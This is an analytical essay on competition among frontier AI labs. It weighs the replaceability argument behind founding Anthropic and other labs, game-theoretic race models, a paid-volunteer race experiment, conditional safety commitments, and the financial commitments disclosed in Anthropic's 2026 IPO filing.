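Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. OpenAI had already signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman, according to a person who spoke to Amodei at the time. Amodei says only that he and his co-founders trusted one another and shared the same values.

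Anthropic also had a scientific reason for building large models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need them because some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of the danger, and will probably need a large model to study. The company admitted that this kind of safety research could speed up the technology it is meant to make safe.

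This is a better argument than Altman's email, but it shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models. It supports founding a new company only if the existing labs wouldn't give careful people that access, or wouldn't act on what they found. Amodei and his colleagues had ample access as senior people at OpenAI, so their decision to leave suggests that they had stopped expecting OpenAI to act on safety findings.

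Musk started xAI in March 2023. He had hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023) and was unhappy with what it had become. That July, Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would serve human interests. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. He said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, to avoid the commercial pressure he had seen at OpenAI. The four men who had argued about control in September 2017 now worked at three competing companies.

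### The argument in premises

Most of these founders relied on some version of what is called the replaceability argument, which says that one may build a dangerous technology because others would build it anyway, and less carefully. It has three premises:

1. Powerful AI will be built anyway.
2. We would build it more safely than the others.
3. Our entry speeds the field up only a little.

If all three are true, a new lab lowers the total risk. The size of the reduction depends on numbers nobody knows, but an invented example shows how to calculate it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab builds powerful AI first and 10% if the new, careful lab does, and the new lab has a 25% chance of being first. The total risk is then a quarter of 10% plus three quarters of 20%, or 17.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points lower than it would be without the new lab.

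The new lab also hires people, publishes ideas and gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so powerful AI arrives earlier and the world has less time to prepare. If this speed-up adds one point of risk, entry is still worthwhile. If it adds four, the world would have been safer without the careful lab, even though the lab really is careful. The break-even point is 2.5 points, and it moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

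| Change to the invented example | Total risk after entry, before any speed-up | Speed-up that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| The new lab has a 50% chance of being first | 15% | 5 points |
| The new lab is only slightly safer (16%, not 10%) | 19% | 1 point |
| Its example makes the careless lab safer (18%, not 20%) | 16% | 4 points |
| Competition makes the careless lab worse (24%, not 20%) | 20.5% | None, because entry has already raised the risk |

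The last two rows matter most in practice. The careless lab will probably be first, so a small change in its behavior can outweigh everything the careful lab does with its own models. In this example, if competition makes the careless lab 3.4 points more dangerous, the careful lab's entry does harm even without any speed-up.

The second premise is also easy to believe about oneself. Suppose four founders in turn accept the argument and together displace the original careless lab, each adding one percentage point of risk by speeding up development. The total risk is 14% if all four are as careful as they think, but 24% if all four are wrong about themselves. The real founders have doubted one another on this very question. Sutskever and Brockman didn't trust Musk with AGI, Amodei reportedly didn't trust Altman and Brockman, and Musk came to distrust OpenAI as a whole. Either at least some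 of the people who thought they were the careful ones were wrong, or their closest colleagues misjudged them.

The arithmetic leaves out the founders' fear of a dictatorship. Someone who thinks it would be a disaster for a single company to have a perfectly obedient superintelligence could accept a higher risk of accident so that there are several labs. That position is coherent, but it is a different argument from the claim that starting another lab makes AI safer.

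### The race to the top

The first premise, that AI is inevitable, needs evidence from the history of other technologies. The other two depend largely on how a careful lab affects its rivals. Amodei calls his theory of this effect the "Race to the Top".

Amodei set it out again in November 2026. In his account, Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible, and market-like forces would push other companies to adopt them. He says the strategy does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Rivals can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public judge the industry. He claims that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist. This is the conclusion of the replaceability argument, reached by the reasoning in the fourth row of the table.

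Recruitment is the way Anthropic influences other companies that Amodei describes most concretely. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and many joined because they had heard about some responsible practice there. When candidates accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. The mechanism makes sense, because the labs compete hard for a small number of people and managers notice when they lose a candidate. But Amodei gives no figures to support the claim, and he is describing his own success.

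He also concedes the main difficulty, which is that the strategy works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

Mowshowitz builds his criticism on these two admissions. In his view, Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and it draws its rivals into both. That would be worthwhile if the race to the top led to high enough safety standards, but he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He also argues that if a company in second place, or tied for first, can get others to raise their standards, it doesn't need to push the frontier to have influence. He likes the recruiting story, but notes that some candidates may praise a practice mainly because they think it will get them hired.

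The best reply to him is that Anthropic should be judged by whether it leaves the field safer than it would be without Anthropic, not by whether it is safe enough in absolute terms. If the other labs would have raced toward superintelligence anyway, a mediocre standard that they copy is better than none. It is also hard to aim for second place when the leading labs are a few months apart. A company that deliberately releases weaker models may end up in fourth place, with less money for compute and fewer candidates to send messages to its rivals.

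This reply is strong against the complaint about standards but weaker against the point about second place. It shows only that Anthropic must stay close to the frontier, and Amodei grants that a lab that isn't leading has some of the same influence. How much more influence a lab gains by leading, and how much its lead speeds up other labs, are empirical questions.

### The early Claude

The best-documented test came in 2022. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company had about fifty employees and could have had the most talked-about product in the industry. Amodei held it back because he was afraid of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

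In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reports. He had been less sure in 2024, when he told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo estimates it likely cost the company billions of dollars.

This is good evidence that Anthropic was, at least then, willing to give something up for caution. It also supports a short-term version of the first premise, since another company released a similar product within months. But it counts against the third premise. Holding Claude back made sense only if a start-up of fifty people could set off a race by releasing one chatbot. If Amodei was right about that, a new lab can greatly speed up the field if it chooses to.

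The restraint was also limited. Anthropic delayed a release, but Amodei said that once ChatGPT was out, the arms race had begun and the company could launch its own model. By March 2024 its Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable model available to the public. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and that they dropped this policy without clearly saying so. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic began with roughly the strategy that Mowshowitz recommends and then chose to abandon it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has since overtaken OpenAI, thanks to growth that followed the release of its programming tool Claude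 Code. It is hard for a company in that position to argue that it has little effect on the pace of AI development.

### What ChatGPT did to Google

OpenAI's history is harder to reconcile with the third premise. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build powerful AI first, but the lab he co-founded gave Google its strongest reason to hurry. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Investors also put large amounts of money into the whole industry.

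OpenAI had also helped its rival years earlier by publishing its algorithms. In July 2017, Sutskever included in the week's good news to Musk that DeepMind had used one of them to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles.

It's hard to say how much all this sped up AI development. Amodei says a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were in 2022, so someone would probably have released a popular chatbot before long, and the speed-up may have been months rather than years. ChatGPT also alarmed regulators about risks that Amodei had been worrying about for years. If the first popular chatbot had come later and been more capable, they might have had less time to react. But even a modest speed-up can cancel the benefit of a careful entrant, as the example above shows, and in this case the entrant's safety advantage was in doubt.

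### What other labs copied

The evidence for the race to the top is mostly timing. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that this timing doesn't prove Anthropic caused the later policies, because all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators. He's right, but Anthropic gave the others an example to copy, which probably made the policies appear sooner and look more alike.

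Embedded evaluators are a clearer case, because one company visibly moved first on a specific and unusual measure. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting these outside inspectors, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Mowshowitz calls both commitments excellent, but adds that the labs have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. The 2023 policies had a similar weakness. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told Perrigo that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

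So labs do copy one another's safety practices, at least in their written policies. They also copy products and capabilities, which bring in revenue. Nobody has a good way to weigh a shared policy document against a few months of faster progress, so informed people can look at the same record and disagree about whether Anthropic's existence has made the world safer.

It's also unclear how large Anthropic's safety advantage is. Anthropic says about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That share is hard to judge without comparable figures from other labs. It sounds low for a company founded for the sake of safety, though some safety research needs little compute.

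The advantage can also shrink. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admits his company struggles to balance safety with profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz draws two conclusions from the document Anthropic prepared for investors that autumn: the company will not slow down alone, apart from admitting evaluators, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. In their argument, the founders treat their carefulness as fixed, like the 10% in the example, but if a company must match its competitors' speed to survive, its carefulness depends partly on those competitors.

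## How competition pushes a careful lab to hurry

Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of how rivals affect a lab's caution. The models show which features of a race make it more dangerous, though they can't forecast what a real lab will do.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They assumed that only the winner's AI would matter, because it would transform the world, and that precautions slow a team down. Their model needs only a few symbols:

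- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability. Each team draws its own at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
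- *μ* also measures how much skill matters. When *μ* is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by skimping on safety.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In this table, *x* is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the best team and the runner-up. Safety can't go above 1, so a larger result means total safety.

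| What teams know | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e*, for the best team | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *μ* < *e*; otherwise add (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] |

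Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and suppose at first that neither knows anything about capability. Both set safety at 0.6, and one considers cutting it by 0.01. The cut would raise its chance of winning by about 0.01, and winning is worth 0.6 to it, so it would gain about 0.006. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the cut would make those wins slightly more dangerous, so it would lose 0.005. Because the gain is larger, the cut is worthwhile, and further cuts remain so until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%.

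Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. The more capable team still wins. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

Suppose both capabilities are public, say 0.8 and 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would be 0.5, and the runner-up could beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. With *e* = 1, the runner-up gets nothing from losing, so it would take that risk. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, the size of the gap in capability. The runner-up could then do no better than tie, even if it dropped every precaution. The gap averages one third, so the chance of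 disaster is again 67%.

Changing one number at a time in the formulas shows what matters:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

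More teams usually mean more danger, because a team that wins only a fifth of the time has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take more risk, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

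In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take chances. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

Their most surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. When *μ* = 2, teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities take every precaution, because skimping on safety gains them too little on average. But skimping does help in some situations, and a team with more information can recognize them. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take that risk, and so does a leader that learns its closest rival is just behind.

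The situation of frontier labs probably resembles the case in which everyone's capability is public. Independent groups rank the labs' AI systems, and the leaders are often only a few months apart. In the model, a developer that is so narrowly ahead can take very few safety precautions without risking its lead.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because they come from the values put into the formulas. In the model, each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real lab can add precautions when it sees something alarming. A real lab in third place could also cause a disaster, which the model rules out.

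### How much faster than an agreed pace?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team gains speed by giving up safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan instead asks how fast labs choose to go when speed itself is dangerous. Gan models the "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Safety research continues during this period, and its findings make every later model less dangerous, so a slower takeoff can be safer.

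In this model, a lab that arrives early gets its money sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all the labs own.

Gan then asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He calls this amount the hurdle. If one rule sets the pace for all the labs, the hurdle is just *r*, the monthly cost of waiting for money. Some lab will win the prize whatever the pace, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from hurrying to win it. For a lab in a race, the hurdle is

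*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning.

With three labs and *r* at 0.25% a month, the hurdle under a common rule is 0.25%. The hurdle for a racing lab is about 8.3%, or 33 times as high. This is the same 0.25%, plus 0.5% because a lab bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, plus 7.5% from the contest for the prize.

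Gan took several of his inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which three labs at full speed finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then calculated that the contest must have a strength of *κ* = 0.075 to make them do so. At that strength, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third. The model therefore assumes that labs race and shows how much the prize must matter if they do.

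| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point gap between the race and the common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the danger that its research adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, because a lab that bears a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to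 every private gain from speed.

The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, Gan can't find any strength of contest that fits the racing speed he assumes.

The common rule's 0.06% is close to a halt in capability research, but it would be unwise to take the number literally. Gan leaves the labs' income from customers out of their payoffs, so he probably understates how much money they would lose by delaying. He also assumes that safety researchers keep learning at a steady rate however slowly models improve. If they need stronger models to study, as Anthropic has argued, they would learn less during a long delay. If they learned nothing, delay in Gan's model would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

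The direction of the results is more believable than their size. When Gan raises the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. If the labs also coordinated their pace, the risk would be 4%. A single lab that slows to the coordinated pace lowers the risk to 57%, because its rivals slow down only a little. In this model, a careful lab therefore has a reason to hurry and little power to slow the others.

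### Knowing the score and sharing the findings

Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so hurrying wouldn't help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so a lab deciding whether to speed up would be deciding for the whole field. It would weigh all the danger against getting its money sooner.

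This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In their 2013 model, teams learn one another's positions in the race, and each can still pull ahead by cutting precautions. In Gan's model, teams receive the technology itself as soon as anyone has it, so none can pull ahead.

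Gan's result describes complete and immediate sharing, and no leading American lab is close to that. He accepts that labs publish with a lag and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Incomplete or delayed sharing could well make things worse. Suppose labs publish enough to stay level but keep their latest improvements private. In the 2013 model, two teams with equal and publicly known capabilities end up with no safety at all, because either could win by being slightly more reckless.

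Information about rivals can also help labs cooperate. The 2013 model leaves this out because its teams never make an agreement. A lab that has promised to slow down wants to know whether the others are doing the same. Gan cites recent work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which hidden capabilities make an agreed pace harder to sustain. So knowing a rival's position is dangerous mainly when nothing restrains either lab from using it to race.

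### An experiment with paid volunteers

People may not behave as these equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025 and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Of those recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

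In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a participant forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. They also earned points each round (the participant's own payoff comes first):

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant plays Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Participant plays Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onward it had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize. But a winner, including one who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that person had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

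The prize makes a little recklessness very tempting. In a nine-round race, two participants who always play Safe tie and get 59 points each. With the 90% maximum, a participant who plays Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe wins outright and can expect about 99 points. If both always play Unsafe, they can expect only about 7 points each.

Participants played Unsafe 64% of the time with the 10% maximum, and 56% of the time with both the 60% and 90% maximums. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

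They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of playing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the rival had just done so. This link was much weaker in the type of statistical model they had planned to use, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a participant was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of playing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a round in which the participant had played Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han say these analyses were exploratory and can't establish cause, so the title claims more than the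 data support.

Companies differ from these volunteers in ways that could make them either more or less careful. A lab has a board, customers and a reputation, and its leaders have years to think instead of two minutes. But the volunteers risked only their own money, while a lab's accident could hurt everyone, so a lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. The experiment's most useful finding for AI is probably that people often responded to others' recklessness by being reckless themselves, although the rules never forced them to.

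### What if the winner doesn't take all?

Both models depend on a large reward for being first, which may be smaller than labs think. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies often do better by entering a market later, because they can learn from the leader's research and adapt more easily when conditions change. AI development may also have no point at which one company wins for good, in which case companies race continually to stay ahead.

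The record so far fits this fairly well. OpenAI released the first popular chatbot, and Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot, later overtook OpenAI. If customers keep switching to whichever model is best at the time, a lab can fall a few months behind without losing the market. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive cuts capability research from 50% to 8% of compute and the risk from 75% to 49%.

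Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead permanent if the first lab to automate its research pulls further ahead each month. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but a lab that believes it will has a strong reason to race now. So competitive pressure depends on what labs expect as well as on how the market has behaved so far.

The race models mostly leave out other sources of restraint. Customers avoid products that fail, courts award damages, and regulators fine companies or withdraw approval. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

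These pressures work best against failures that customers notice. A business will drop a model that deletes its files, but it has no good way to tell whether one model is slightly more likely than another to cause a catastrophe. Many of the people a catastrophe would hurt aren't customers, and an AI company couldn't pay for damage larger than everything it owns. Competition for customers may therefore make AI more reliable in ordinary use while doing little to reduce the danger that most worries its developers.

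### A dilemma or a lack of trust?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each lab does better by hurrying whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both take care. Here is an example with invented payoffs, in which higher numbers are better and lab A's comes first:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
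| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. A does better by hurrying either way, so even a promise from B to take care wouldn't change A's best choice.

The race might instead be an assurance game, in which each lab would rather take care as long as the other does:

| Assurance game | B takes care | B hurries |
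|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A hurries | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to take care. If that probability is *p*, taking care gives A an average of 1 + 3*p* and hurrying gives 2 + *p*, so A should take care if *p* is above one half. Both labs can still end up hurrying, but only because they don't trust each other.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, define the problem broadly enough to include both games. They say a lab hurries because of what it expects others to do, but they don't specify what it would do if it expected others to take care. They list five things that help labs cooperate, and each corresponds to a change in the assurance game. More trust raises *p*. A bigger benefit from mutual care raises the 4s, and a smaller advantage from hurrying alone lowers the 3s. A smaller loss for a careful lab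 whose rival hurries raises the 1s, and a worse outcome when both hurry lowers the 2s. If being left behind were worse, so that the 1s became −1s, A would need to be more than 75% sure that B would take care before doing so itself.

The more rivals a lab has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will take care. If a lab has three rivals and each is 90% likely to take care, independently of the others, the chance that all three will is only 73%. Fast progress also makes trust harder. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can respond to a broken promise the next time, but Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

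Which game the labs are in depends partly on how much they fear one another. In the 2013 model with two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, a team would cut its own safety to about 82% even if it were certain that its rival would take every precaution, because doing so would raise its chance of winning from a half to two thirds. With an enmity of 0.5, it wouldn't cut safety at all. The founders who feared that a rival would create an "AGI dictatorship" felt something close to full enmity, and a race between such people is likely to be a true dilemma.

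A lab would ask its rivals to slow down and promise to do the same in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, so its statements can't settle which one it is in. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would ask because it gains when others slow, and it would then keep going. A lab's behavior after it can verify that a rival has slowed is more informative. OpenAI did match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, which looks like assurance, but admitting evaluators slows a lab far less than delaying a model does.

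Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. If every lab assumes its rivals will always hurry, an assurance game will end as badly as a prisoner's dilemma.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

The models predict that labs under pressure will trim their precautions, especially when a rival has done so. The public evidence on testing is limited. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. A race would produce this, but so could other causes. OpenAI was moving toward automated tests at the time, which take less time than tests by people. To blame competition with any confidence, one would need to know whether the reviews got shorter when a rival was about to release something, and whether they missed dangers as a result.

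In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to track AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update objected to this line in particular.

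OpenAI said in the clause that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These are real limits, and a public admission would at least give others a chance to object.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total danger, so the condition becomes easier to meet just when the pressure to weaken safeguards is greatest. This makes the replaceability argument a company rule. If several labs had the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards, while each stayed a little more careful than the lab that went first.

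In the clause's defence, a lab that kept very strict safeguards while its rivals ignored them might lose customers to those rivals without making anyone safer. A promise to be careful as long as others are is also a sensible strategy in an assurance game. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies in a mathematical version of their experiment. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only stable strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

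But a player who follows that copying strategy also returns to Safe as soon as the rival does, while OpenAI's explanation of the clause covers only what happens when a rival is less careful. To reward restraint as well, a lab would have to promise to restore or strengthen its safeguards when its rivals improved theirs.

OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, though this doesn't necessarily mean the 2025 clause still applies in the same form.

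## How invested money and vested interests keep the work going

Competition makes it hard for a lab to slow down, and so do the lab's own commitments. The lab has signed contracts for chips, hired people with scarce skills and sold shares to investors who expect it to grow, and these commitments would remain even if all its rivals stopped.

### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a large technical system becomes harder to redirect as money, skills and institutions gather around it. His example, in a 1969 article, was the German chemical industry's work on hydrogenation, a process that makes substances react with hydrogen.

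The chemical company BASF opened the first factory for synthetic ammonia in 1913. Ammonia goes into both fertiliser and explosives, so during the First World War the German government helped pay for a much larger plant at Leuna. After the war the company had expensive high-pressure equipment and many people who knew how to use it, but less need for either. Its chemists looked for other products and began making methanol, then petrol from coal.

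By the time petrol made from coal at Leuna went on sale in 1927, BASF had merged into the conglomerate IG Farben. The process was expensive, and new oil discoveries and the Depression soon made ordinary petrol very cheap, but IG Farben continued the work. In December 1933 the new Nazi government signed a contract guaranteeing the firm a price and a market for its coal-based petrol. Hughes argued that the firm's investment, and its engineers' attachment to what they knew how to do, had helped push it toward the regime.

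In a later essay, Hughes wrote that society shapes young systems more easily than old ones, which have gained momentum, but that a big enough shock can still redirect an old one, as the oil crisis of the 1970s did with American carmakers. Frontier labs have built up similar investments and vested interests in a few years. But AI chips go out of date much faster than a chemical plant, so a lab must keep finding new money to stay at the frontier.

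David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of how hard it is to foresee harm, Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised.

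AI is unusual because many of its developers warned of catastrophe before they had anything to sell. But legislators can't work out what to forbid from a general warning. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued for limited rules at first. He thought much stronger measures might well become necessary, but that they should wait for better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write rules that would work.

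This is a reasonable way to avoid bad regulation, but the commitments grow during the wait. A few months after the essay, Anthropic signed a ten-year contract to buy computing services from Amazon until 2036, which it must pay whether or not it uses them. Such a contract is nearly the opposite of the cheaply reversible decisions that Collingridge advised people to prefer.

### How spending commits a lab to growth

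Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, shows in detail how a lab takes on these commitments. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors, as Mowshowitz notes in his reading of the filing. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion worth, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees.

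Anthropic's financial figures vary in quality. US rules require an auditor to check a company's annual accounts before it goes public, but not its accounts for part of a year. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market commentary, notes that the third-quarter figures are unaudited. Rai's *Anthropic IPO* gives a run rate from the filing, but this is only the company's recent sales projected over a year.

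| Anthropic's figures | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Annual accounts |
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company's half-year figures |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company's figures, unaudited |
| Annual run rate at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company's projection |
| Computing costs in 2025 | $7.33 billion | Annual accounts |
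| Computing costs, January to June 2026 | Nearly $9 billion | Company's half-year figures |
| Computing costs, July to September 2026 | About $5 billion | Company's figures, unaudited |
| Binding commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 | At least $417 billion | Contracts described in the filing |
| Total including cancellable or planned contracts | About $800 billion to $900 billion | Outside readers' estimates from the filing |

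Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was a loss on paper. The company had borrowed through notes that investors could convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose with the company's valuation. Over the first nine months of the year, its operating loss was $1.3 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

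The computing contracts are the bigger burden. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, regardless of how much of their computing power it uses. It also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 with SpaceXAI, a rival lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. From December, the SpaceXAI deals cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

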